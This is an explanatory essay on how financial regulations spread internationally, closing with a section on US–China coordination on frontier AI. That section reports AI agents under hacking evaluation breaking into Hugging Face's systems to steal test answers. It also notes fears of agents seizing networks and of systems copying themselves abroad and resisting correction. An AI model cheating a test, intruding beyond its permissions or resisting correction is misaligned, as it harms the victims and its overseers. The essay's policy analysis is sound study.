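Both governments gave in to political pressure, but they had different reasons to resist. The Seychelles hoped to sell protection from the law, which would have become more valuable as other countries grew stricter. Turkey had no comparable scheme, and its delay was probably due more to low priority and domestic opposition. Neither case shows whether investors would have left, because both governments acted before anyone could find out.

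It was much easier to get countries to pass laws than to enforce them. According to ESAAMLG (2018), the group that evaluates eastern and southern African countries alongside FATF, the Seychelles replaced its 1996 act in 2006 with one that provided for a financial intelligence unit, which receives and analyses banks' reports of suspicious transactions. By 2025 the Seychelles was compliant or largely compliant with 35 of FATF's 40 recommendations. But ESAAMLG (2025) still found it only partially compliant with the recommendation on freezing terrorists' assets, as it had in 2018, 2021 and 2024.

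Turkey also had most of the required laws by 2021, when FATF's *Turkey's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing* rated it compliant or largely compliant with 31 of the 40 recommendations. FATF nonetheless put Turkey on the grey list that year, because it also judges whether authorities use the laws they have. Turkey stayed on the list until June 2024. The News International's *FATF removes Turkey from grey list* quotes Turkey's vice president saying that investors' confidence in the financial system had become "even stronger".

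### Do banks punish the countries on the list?

Julia Morse, a political scientist, argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that FATF's lists work because banks and investors use them to identify risky countries. In her account, banks then move money away or demand more checks, and the listed government reforms to get the business back. On this view, political pressure from FATF creates market pressure that didn't exist before.

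Morse tested whether listed countries passed laws against financing terrorism sooner than others. She used survival analysis, a method from medicine that compares how quickly an event occurs in different groups and can include cases where it hasn't yet occurred. She found that listed countries did pass these laws sooner, and that the difference was greater for countries with closer ties to foreign banks. Her research also forms a chapter of *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*.

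She also examined quarterly data from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, roughly the money that a country's banks owe to foreigners. She compared each country with itself over time, controlling for inflation, growth, debt and other economic conditions, and estimated that listing reduced these liabilities by about 14.5 percent (a fall of 0.157 in their natural logarithm).

Case-Ruchala and Nance reproduced the result and found that it rested on only 10 of the 47 countries listed in the period. The original analysis had dropped every quarter in which any economic figure was missing, leaving 656 of more than 3,000 observations. Removing the controls but keeping the same 656 observations hardly changed the estimate. When they used all 47 listed countries, the estimate shrank to −0.029, a fall of about 2.9 percent, and was not statistically significant. They also found no significant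 effect on foreigners' purchases of shares and bonds.

| Estimate | Listed countries | Observations | Effect on the logarithm | Change in liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse's model, with controls | 10 | 656 | −0.157 | −14.5 percent |
| Same observations, no controls | 10 | 656 | −0.148 | −13.8 percent |
| All available observations, no controls | 47 | 2,680 | −0.029 | −2.9 percent |

This seriously weakens the claim that listing typically cuts bank funding by a seventh, though listing may still have an effect. The standard error of the last estimate is 0.019, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 6 percent to a rise of about 1 percent. Leaving out the controls also makes it harder to separate the effect of listing from that of a recession at the same time.

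Other studies also disagree. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (2016) examined 126 countries from 1996 to 2014 and found that listing generally did not drive capital away. One possible reason, described in the EU Tax Observatory's summary of the research, is that a listing may also attract customers who want to avoid strict rules. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) found negative correlations mainly between 2008 and 2015, and some positive ones later.

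The newest estimates support Morse's view. Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed, and used a machine learning method to choose among many possible economic controls. They found that grey-listing reduced inflows of money by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly national income. For a country with a quarterly income of $10 billion, that is $130 million to $260 million. Outflows changed less. After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned.

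They also estimated a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at the moment of publication. They attribute it to banks' compliance software, which sorts countries by risk and updates the classification when FATF publishes its list, triggering extra checks even if everyone expected the listing. The drop is consistent with earlier research they review, which used records from the interbank messaging system SWIFT and found a 7 to 10 percent decline in the number of payments that listed countries received.

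However, the study uses quarterly data, so a drop in inflows at publication could reflect something else that happened in the same three months. The data also can't distinguish money that moved into cash or cryptocurrency from money that never arrived. Overall, the evidence suggests a moderate loss of inflows in many listed countries, especially developing countries with open economies, but not a general flight of capital.

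A listing might also influence governments that lose nothing from it. Case-Ruchala and Nance recount an interview in which a German finance ministry official insisted that governments feared the lists would harm them financially. When the interviewer asked for an example, he replied, "It's simply believed." If governments reform quickly because they expect to lose money, researchers will see few losses. But somebody must have spread the belief, and FATF's meetings are an obvious place for officials to have heard it.

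### Why poor countries adopted rules that suited them badly

Money laundering rules require banks to verify who their customers are, which is difficult where many people have no identity documents and do most of their business in cash. Enforcing the rules also takes investigators and prosecutors whom a poor country could use elsewhere. Development agencies promoted the rules as good for growth, but Williams (2008) found hardly any substantial evidence for this and attributed the agencies' interest to Western states' own aims.

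In *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), Jason Sharman, another political scientist, emphasized three reasons developing countries adopted the rules: coercion, competition for investors, and mimicry, in which officials copy a policy because respectable states have it. He argued that these countries had not adopted the rules because evidence convinced them that the rules worked. In *The Bark Is the Bite* (2009), he added that a blacklist does harm by damaging a country's reputation. Local bankers and lawyers then fear for their business and press the government to reform, even without formal sanctions.

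Sharman's "coercion" is political pressure, and his "competition" is market pressure. Mimicry is harder to classify. It resembles the socialization that Slaughter describes, because officials adopt the standards of a group they want to belong to, but they need not debate whether the rule is any good. His account therefore counts against the hopeful version of the network theory, in which regulators exchange experience and adopt the better method.

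Some researchers give persuasion more credit. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite Rainer Hülsse, who argued that FATF had to convince officials that money laundering was an important problem before it could offer them a solution. They also cite Nance's earlier conclusion that FATF had less effect when it emphasized enforcement over spreading knowledge, which would be surprising if fear were all that mattered. But FATF may have emphasized enforcement most with the most resistant governments, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence about which method works better.

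### Why adoption spread further than enforcement

The pressures that lead a government to pass a law may give it little reason to enforce it. Suppose a good reputation with foreign investors is worth 5 to a country, passing the law costs 1, and passing and enforcing it costs 3. If the government doesn't enforce the law, outsiders find out with probability *q*, and the country then gets none of the benefit to its reputation.

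- Pass and enforce: 5 − 3 = 2
- Pass and don't enforce: 5(1 − *q*) − 1 = 4 − 5*q*

Not enforcing is the better choice whenever *q* is below 0.4. Market pressure should therefore produce real enforcement only when outsiders have a good chance of noticing its absence. That chance is poor for bank capital, because judging whether a loan is bad requires access to the bank's files. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* reports that regulators seem to improve their reputation about as much by adopting part of Basel II and III as by adopting all of both, which suggests that investors don't look very closely.

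Political pressure has the same weakness if it is aimed only at getting laws passed. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96 percent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet field experiments show that banks often fail to screen customers as the law requires, and banks in wealthy countries were among the worst. FATF's evaluations make such failures more likely to be discovered, and the round that began in late 2025 places more weight on whether countries' systems work in practice. But evaluations are years apart, and evaluators on a ten-day visit can examine only a small part of what banks do.

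Market pressure therefore explains the spread of bank capital rules fairly well, particularly where banks wanted to do business abroad. It is a poor explanation for the start of the campaign against money laundering, since the Seychelles expected to profit by refusing to adopt the rules. That campaign began with political pressure, and FATF's lists later added some market pressure. Persuasion explains a few adoptions that are otherwise hard to understand, such as Bolivia's, and some of the details that regulators chose to copy.

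Persuasion may matter more for enforcement than for adoption, but there is little evidence for this. Nigeria's regulators supported Basel II but held back on enforcing it because they feared bringing down weak banks.

The United States, the dominant market, has its own gaps in enforcement. Anonymous companies are a common way to hide dirty money. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small American companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

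## What happens when a second large market appears

Simmons's theory assumes one dominant centre, or two with the same goals. Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, asks what happens when the governments of large markets disagree. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argues that international rules depend on agreement among the governments with the largest markets, which he calls great powers. He counted two at the time, the United States and the European Union.

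### How agreement between large markets shapes the rules

Foreign companies have to meet a large market's rules to sell there. Because making different versions of a product is expensive, many companies follow those rules everywhere, and some ask their own governments to adopt them. A large market therefore gives its government bargaining power even if the government makes no threats.

Drezner summarized the book in an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. His main claim is that agreement among the great powers is "necessary and sufficient" for effective global rules on any matter that crosses borders. He thinks it is sufficient because great powers can get around smaller countries' objections by moving the decision to another organization. For example, the Americans and Europeans turned to ICANN, a private non-profit that manages internet addresses, when the International Telecommunication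 Union, a UN agency open to all countries, was an obstacle to their plans for the internet.

Great powers will agree on a common rule only if it is worth more to them than the cost of adjusting to it. Drezner argues that globalization has made common rules more valuable but has hardly reduced the cost of changing old ones. Suppose a common rule would be worth 4 to each of two large markets, A and B, but one of them must give up its present rule to get it.

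| Cost to A of switching | Cost to B of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | A switches and gains 1, while B gains 4 |
| 6 | 9 | A would lose 2 by switching, but B could pay it 3, leaving each of them 1 better off |
| 10 | 12 | No deal, because the two would gain 8 between them and the cheaper switch costs 10 |

The second deal may also fail, since regulators rarely have anything to pay with. In the third case, no payment would help, and electrical sockets are a real example. Travellers would like every country to use the same plug, but rewiring a country costs far more than buying adapters.

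According to Drezner, adjustment costs have the most political effect when the people who bear them can't easily move into another business. A farmer, for example, has more reason to fight a new rule than an investor who can sell her shares the same afternoon. Drezner therefore expects the least agreement on rules about land, labour and consumer products, although these parts of the economy are among the least globalized.

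The position of smaller countries determines what form the agreement or disagreement takes.

| Outcome | Do the large markets agree? | Where other countries stand | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonized rules | Yes | Most want the same thing | Technical rules for the internet |
| Rules set by a club and imposed | Yes | Many resist | FATF's standards on money laundering |
| Rival standards | No | Each large market has other countries close to its own position | Genetically modified crops |
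| Sham standards | No | Many are far from all the large markets | Limits on online content |

The club outcome resembles Simmons's account of money laundering, but Drezner adds that political pressure works only if the large markets agree. The United States and the EU disagreed about genetically modified crops. Each promoted its own rules in international bodies it expected to be friendly, and neither persuaded the other. Other countries split between the two approaches.

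A sham standard is an international standard that is formally adopted but doesn't change conduct because it is too vague or isn't enforced. Governments that disagree may still sign one, because it commits them to little and lets them tell voters that they have acted.

Drezner tested the theory on subjects that should have been difficult for it. He chose the internet and finance because globalization was supposed to have weakened governments most in those areas, and genetically modified crops and medicines because campaigners had claimed victories over governments. He concedes that medicines may not fit the theory. In 2001 campaigners helped developing countries win more freedom to override drug patents to protect public health. The United States then put stricter patent rules into trade agreements with individual countries, which Drezner takes as evidence that the victory was short-lived.

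### China as a third large market

Drezner has since added China to the list of great powers and concluded that truly global economic rules now need its consent. This makes agreement harder. If the United States and the EU would both accept rule X, Y or Z but China would accept only Z, then Z is the only rule all three can agree on. If China insists on a fourth rule that the other two reject, they can't agree on any.

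The American constitution protects a good deal of speech that European countries restrict, and China bans much more, including "smearing national heroes and martyrs". Changing position would be politically very damaging for any of the three. Drezner therefore predicts sham governance of online content, in which governments sign a few token global agreements and go on regulating the internet as they like at home. He does not expect this to change for a generation.

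Even if he is right about online content, the size of China's economy doesn't show how much influence it has in every industry. China's stock market is one of the largest in the world, but foreign companies raise hardly any money there, so they wouldn't worry much if China threatened to exclude them.

### Objections to the theory

Raustiala found Drezner's argument largely persuasive. His response in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007) dealt mostly with campaign groups. He agreed that they have little influence over particular decisions and that governments can shut them out, but he argued that their presence leads people to expect international bodies to be as open and accountable as national governments. Complaints about a lack of democracy had already helped slow European integration, and he thought they might slow global rule-making too.

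Raustiala also points out that lobbyists moved to Washington in large numbers as the federal government became more powerful, so their arrival was a sign of its strength. This supports Drezner's view that governments remain in charge.

Ann Florini, a scholar of global governance who took part in the same exchange, made the more damaging objection that globalization influences what governments think their interests are. If so, two great powers may agree because campaigners or foreign regulators have changed what one of them wants. Drezner's theory leaves out that change because it starts from interests that have already formed. Newman and Posner's finding that international standards influenced the Dodd-Frank Act is an example of the influence Florini described.

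The claim that agreement is sufficient also looks too strong given the campaign against money laundering. Agreement between the United States and Europe was enough to get laws passed almost everywhere, but not to get them enforced.

Data privacy raises doubts about whether large markets must agree for rules to converge. The EU restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, and the United States campaigned against this approach. Bach and Newman report that by 2004 nearly thirty countries, including Japan, Canada and Australia, had copied the European rules. Those three had previously taken the American approach. Under Drezner's theory, two rival camps should have formed, but almost no countries sided with the United States.

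### Legal authority and expertise

Bach and Newman attribute the result to regulatory capacity, which they divide into three parts. A regulator needs expertise, meaning trained staff, money and experience. It needs clear responsibility for the subject, so that other domestic agencies don't pursue competing policies. It also needs legal power to punish foreigners who ignore its rules, ideally by shutting them out of the market.

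They treat the three parts as multiplying one another, so that a regulator with none of one part has no capacity at all. Suppose three jurisdictions have equally large markets, and an observer scores each part from 0 to 10:

- Moderate on all three: 6 × 6 × 6 = 216
- Expert and united, but with weak legal powers: 8 × 8 × 2 = 128
- Very expert and united, but unable to punish anyone: 9 × 9 × 0 = 0

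The scores add up to 18 in every case. Bach and Newman assess capacity in words, so the numbers only illustrate the idea.

On privacy, European regulators had all three parts. In the United States, several agencies shared responsibility for privacy, and none had staff dedicated to it. The United States had more leverage when it demanded information about airline passengers, because its customs officials could block flights. The EU gave up some of the data it had wanted to protect, but won limits on what airlines had to hand over.

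Stock markets provide another test. Bach and Newman compare the value of American stock markets with that of the five main European ones. The American markets were worth almost 5 times as much in 1983 and less than twice as much in 1991, yet the United States kept rejecting European demands. After the late 1990s the ratio was fairly steady at about 2.5, but the Europeans began to get their way. In 2002, for example, the EU required each financial conglomerate to have a single supervisor for all its operations. American regulators had to revise their rules so that the EU would accept them as supervisors of American firms.

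European influence grew after about 1991, when it should have peaked if only market size mattered. Bach and Newman, drawing partly on research by Elliot Posner, attribute this growth to reforms in Europe. By 1994 every EU member had an independent securities regulator, and these regulators then began to coordinate their positions. The reforms came before the growth in influence, as their theory requires. However, the evidence covers only two industries, and the EU was also becoming more closely integrated in other ways.

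### Accounting standards

Simmons expected accounting rules to converge on American practice, because the SEC made foreign companies that wanted American investors restate their results under American rules, as Daimler-Benz did.

From 2005 the EU required companies listed on its stock exchanges to prepare their group accounts under the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board. The European Commission had considered American standards but objected that Europeans had no influence over them. The EU's switch made the international standards more attractive elsewhere, because investors and accountants in many countries would know them. Australia adopted them in the same year, and Canada and South Korea followed in 2011.

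In November 2007, the SEC voted to stop requiring foreign companies that used the international standards to restate their results under American rules. It accepted only the standards as the board had issued them, not versions that governments had altered. The EU had some leverage over this decision because its laws would have required American companies selling securities in Europe to restate their accounts unless it judged American standards equivalent. It did so in December 2008.

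American companies did not switch to the international accounting standards. In 2008 the SEC proposed a timetable under which they might have begun using them in 2014, but it never adopted it. A 2012 staff report did not recommend the change. Companies would have had to retrain staff and replace systems, and many American laws and loan contracts refer to American accounting rules. In 2014 the American and international boards agreed on nearly identical rules for recording revenue, but they kept different rules on other subjects, including losses on loans.

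Simmons was right that accounting rules would converge mainly because of market pressure, and that no international body would need to punish anyone. Her view that foreign accounting did the United States little harm also helps explain why American regulators could tolerate different rules. She was wrong about which rules would spread, and she underestimated the international board. The best defence of her forecast is that the international standards resemble American ones in their emphasis on informing investors, and that the SEC influenced their development in the 1990s. Many countries therefore moved towards American ideas about accounting without adopting American standards.

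Drezner's theory explains the American refusal well. Switching would have been expensive, and most American companies had little to gain. The result resembles rival standards, but without the stalemate he describes over genetically modified crops, because each side lets foreign companies use the other's standards.

His table does not include this kind of mutual recognition. In the earlier example, where switching cost 10 or 12, A and B had no deal worth making. Suppose recognition would give each of them 2 of the 4 that a common rule would bring, less 0.5 for investors' extra work. Each would be 1.5 better off without changing its own rule.

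The United States and the EU also used recognition to settle several disputes after the 2008 financial crisis. *Regulatory power, post-crisis transatlantic disputes and the network structure* examines those over hedge funds, bank structure and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). A clearing house, which guarantees that both sides of a derivatives contract get paid, can handle each contract only once, under either American or European rules, so the parties can't obey both if the rules conflict. Quaglia argues that financial companies with business on both sides of the Atlantic pressed the authorities to settle. Firms may therefore bring regulators in two large markets closer to agreement if they earn enough in both.

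Recognition requires some confidence in the other country's regulators. *Foreign Private Issuers in 2026* (Zepralka, Walsh and Zaefen, 2026) explains that the SEC has traditionally given foreign companies concessions because it assumed their home countries regulated them. By 2023, about 55 percent of the companies filing the SEC's standard annual report for foreign issuers traded almost entirely in the United States. Companies based or incorporated in China made up almost 30 percent of the total, up from about 5 percent in 2003. In June 2025 the SEC asked for comments on whether to narrow the concessions, but by June 2026 it had not proposed a rule.

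### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

Investors rely on auditors to check companies' accounts. Since 2002, American law has required the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect firms that audit companies listed in the United States, wherever those firms are based. China kept the inspectors out for years, citing its sovereignty and laws on state secrets.

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. It requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting auditors fully. If a company uses one of those auditors for two consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in its shares. The limit was three years until Congress shortened it in December 2022.

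The PCAOB determined in December 2021 that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. About 200 companies faced delisting (Accounting Today, *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*). In August 2022 Chinese regulators signed an agreement that Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, said allowed complete access with "no loopholes and no exceptions" (Compliance Week, *‘A step in the process’*).

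The inspectors chose to inspect KPMG's firm in mainland China and PwC's in Hong Kong without consulting the Chinese government. TMTPost reported that they saw complete audit files and could question the staff. That December the PCAOB withdrew its findings against China and Hong Kong. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* reports that Williams credited the leverage Congress had created.

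In the first results, seven of the eight audits examined had unacceptable deficiencies, according to Nicodemus, the editor of Compliance Week. Prentice and Price of Reuters reported that the two firms had 40 percent of the market for audits of American-listed companies by auditors in China and Hong Kong. They added that the PCAOB usually finds such problems when it first inspects a country's auditors, so the results don't show that Chinese audits were unusually bad.

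Access has continued, but American officials are not sure it is complete. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, said new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement, according to Roland's *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (2026). In October the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior Chinese regulators in Beijing. This was the first visit to China by a PCAOB chair, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The PCAOB has no determination in effect against any country, according to its page *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, so the threat of delisting is suspended. The PCAOB must reconsider the question at least once a year.

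### What market access can extract from a rival

China conceded something it had refused for years, even though it is a great power by Drezner's measure and disagreed with the United States. His theory would seem to predict a stalemate or a sham. The result makes more sense if market size is measured within the business concerned. Bach and Newman note that some scholars, including Oatley and Nabors, measure it this way. Many Chinese companies wanted to raise money in New York, but few American companies wanted to raise money in Shanghai, so China could not make an equivalent threat. It can in some other businesses. China refines most of the world's rare earth minerals, and when it restricted exports of them in 2025, the United States soon had to bargain.

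The alternatives open to Chinese companies also limited the American threat. Suppose a New York listing is worth 10 to them and a Hong Kong listing 7, and the Chinese government loses 2 by admitting inspectors.

- Admit the inspectors: 10 − 2 = 8
- Refuse and move to Hong Kong: 7

China admits them. But if Hong Kong's market grows until a listing there is worth 9, China does better to refuse. The United States can extract at most the difference in value between its own market and the next best one, which may be small even when the US market is enormous.

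In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, China Life and three other state-controlled companies announced that they would withdraw from the New York Stock Exchange. They cited reasons such as low trading and the cost of staying listed, but withdrawing also meant that American inspectors could not examine their future audits. Regulators who set conditions on market access are likely to get the fewest concessions from companies whose secrets their home government values most, because that government can withdraw them from the market.

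Inspection was also a fairly easy concession to check. Inspectors know at once if an official refuses to hand over a file, and the PCAOB can then revive the threat of delisting. They are less likely to notice if somebody removes an important paper before they arrive. Checking also takes people and money. In 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 enforcement cases against auditors before Williams left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. These figures cover auditors of all nationalities, and a change of leadership often slows an agency down, but a long decline would make the threat of delisting less convincing.

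The agreement did not change how China regulates companies that sell no shares to Americans, or make it much easier for American shareholders to recover money from a Chinese company that had cheated them. Trading abuses also continued. Zepralka and colleagues cite a late-2025 filing in which Nasdaq reported that Chinese companies accounted for less than 10 percent of its listings but nearly 70 percent of the cases it had referred to regulators since August. The United States had obtained a condition for using its own market, so a Chinese company that did not need that market could ignore the condition.

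## The case that the leading AI powers have reasons to want common limits

A Chinese AI model could do serious damage in the United States even if its developer sold nothing there, and threatening to exclude that developer from the American market would achieve little. American models pose the same problem for China. The two countries would therefore adopt common limits on developing or deploying advanced AI only if each government had its own reasons to want them. In 2025 and 2026, a growing number of academics and heads of AI companies argued that such reasons exist.

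### Harm that one country cannot keep out

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were trying to steal the answers to the test. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to the test. If the victim had been a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have spent those days wondering whether the American government was behind the attack.

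The incident helped persuade Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that AI development must slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic might gain from rules on its rivals, which is a reason to discount his forecast somewhat, though the rules he proposes would slow Anthropic too. In June 2026, he had argued that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, proved that AI could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He thought biological dangers might soon follow.

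Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, also notes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that models and expertise move around the world, and that a failure could have consequences far beyond the country where it began. The Toda Peace Institute uses the same point to argue against plans for coordination among democracies alone. It says that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governance can't be limited to one coalition.

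In Simmons's terms, this is a large negative externality, like the harm that secret bank accounts abroad did to the United States. But the countries that offered those accounts profited from them, while a country whose developers lost control of an AI system would probably suffer along with everyone else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reckless AI project is worth 10 to the country that runs it and causes an expected harm of 8 to that country and 8 to its rival.

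- One country goes ahead: it gets 10 − 8 = 2, and the other gets −8
- Both go ahead: each gets 10 − 8 − 8 = −6
- Neither goes ahead: each gets 0

A common limit is worth 6 to each country. But each country gains 2 by going ahead with its own project, whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The shared harm gives both governments a reason to want the limit, but not to obey it. If the expected harm to each country were 12 instead of 8, each would do better to stop its project even if the other continued, and they would hardly need an agreement.

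Leaders will also want a limit only if they believe the harm is large enough. A leader who puts the harm from each country at 3 expects to get 10 − 3 − 3 = 4 when both countries go ahead, and so has no reason to want a limit. What leaders would have to believe, and which measures would help, depend on the type of harm.

| Harm | How it crosses borders | What leaders have to believe | What would reduce it |
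|---|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a very capable system | The system copies itself to computers abroad or attacks them | That future systems may pursue goals nobody gave them and resist correction | Limits on capability or on the pace of development |
| Somebody uses a model to design a pathogen | The disease spreads, and people anywhere can copy a published model | That models give real help to people who lack the expertise | Tests and safeguards before release, and protection against theft |
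| Agents or criminals carry out a large cyberattack | The networks of different countries are connected | Very little, since agents have already broken into other companies' systems | Better monitoring and quick warnings to other governments |

Loss of control is the best reason to limit AI capability itself, but it is also the danger that a sceptical leader can most easily dismiss. Yet expert opinion does not justify complacency. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Cyberattacks are much easier to imagine, but governments use hacking tools themselves and may not want to give them up. They could still agree to warn each other about accidents.

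### Equal terms for developers

American regulators supported common bank capital rules partly because their own banks complained that foreign rivals faced looser rules. AI developers might similarly press for common limits if domestic rules were costly enough. By December 2026 the United States had no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI (the most capable models), but three states had passed their own laws.

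California's SB 53 came first, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York passed the RAISE Act and then amended it to resemble California's law more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says this should make it easier for developers to comply with both. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, modelled largely on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

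| Law | Takes effect | Main duties of large developers | Reports of serious incidents | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and protect whistleblowers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people may be about to die | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety protocols, file a disclosure statement and help pay for the regulator | Within 72 hours | No |
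| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Publish safety practices and give employees an anonymous way to report concerns | Yes | Every year from 2028 |

Mondaq compares the reporting deadlines in California and New York, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the disclosure statement and the fee. The audit is the largest addition in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and requires developers to send monthly updates to employees who report concerns.

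These duties probably cost too little to make developers campaign for the same rules in China. Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year and spends $10 million on frameworks, reports and audits. That is 0.1 percent of its revenue, so a foreign rival that spent nothing could barely undercut it. Now suppose a law makes the company hold back its best model for three months, and a tenth of its customers leave for a foreign rival. The company loses $250 million in revenue that quarter, 25 times its annual spending on the duties, and more if the customers don't return. Bank capital rules were closer to the second case because they affected the cost of every loan.

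The state laws also apply to foreign developers to some extent. New York's law covers models that operate in the state, wherever the developer is based, so a Chinese company large enough to qualify would have the same duties there as an American one. An American developer has less reason to seek a treaty when its rivals already face the same rule in its home market.

The laws have created some demand for harmonization, but mainly within the United States. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026). Lehane supports all three laws and hopes that enough states will copy them to create a national baseline, which Congress could then adopt. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism". A national baseline would spare the company from meeting different rules in each state, but it would do nothing about competitors in China.

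### What developers want from an agreement on pace

In 2026, AI companies began to ask for much more than this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that in June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for an international organization that could coordinate action, including a slowdown at the frontier when necessary. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, observes that companies and countries both face intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask it to order one.

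The four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span on September 12, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported in July that many people in the industry thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk going first. Fortune's sources said the laboratories wanted the government to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

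Much of this demand comes from competition between American companies. OpenAI fears losing customers to Anthropic and Google as well as to Chinese developers, and Congress could address the American part of the problem without China. Amodei's plan treats domestic and international competition separately. It asks companies to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. He compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever its rivals did, which suggests that the burden is small enough for one company to accept alone.

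Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined an American law that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without adequate human control. Unlike the state laws, speed limits could cause a company to lose its lead. If Congress imposed them, American developers would have a strong reason to want similar limits in China, and so would a president who wanted to keep the law. That would meet Singer's condition for seeking common rules, which is pressure at home combined with fear of foreign competition.

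By early December 2026 that condition was only partly met. Developers and their employees were asking for regulation, but the White House had chosen a much lighter approach. In late September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A voluntary accord like this gives companies little reason to worry about foreign rivals with laxer rules.

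Developers may also prefer an agreement that preserves their lead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would provide time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead in AI, and in November he proposed coordinating with China while keeping restrictions on chip exports. A Chinese official could see this the way Oatley and Nabors saw the Basel Accord, as an attempt to make foreign competitors bear the burden of American safety. The wish for equal terms therefore explains why American companies would want China included, but not why China would accept the terms they have in mind.

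Even a fair limit would need a unit of measurement, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. California's law sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Mondaq. Capital rules work because regulators can compare one bank's ratio with another's. But a common ceiling on training operations might restrict some companies much less than others if those companies have better methods that let them build equally capable models with less computation.

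### Few countries to persuade

The campaign against money laundering was difficult partly because money driven out of one offshore centre could move to another. Frontier AI, by contrast, requires enormous computing power and scarce expertise, and companies in the United States and China build the most capable models. An agreement between those two governments would therefore cover most of the frontier. Each would have only one important rival to monitor, and neither could rely on others to punish cheating.

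*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training until superintelligence could be developed safely. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Members would locate the world's AI chips, monitor them, and introduce the restrictions in stages.

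The two governments might also agree that others should not have the most dangerous capabilities. Neither would benefit if a terrorist group could design a pathogen. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare this danger to the spread of nuclear weapons, and recommend controls on AI chips and better protection against the theft of models. The Toda Peace Institute wants governments to draw on arms control methods when they design inspections, because those methods had to work between rivals that didn't trust each other.

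The nuclear precedent is encouraging in one respect. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 despite their Cold War rivalry, because both saw that more nuclear powers would make the world more dangerous for them.

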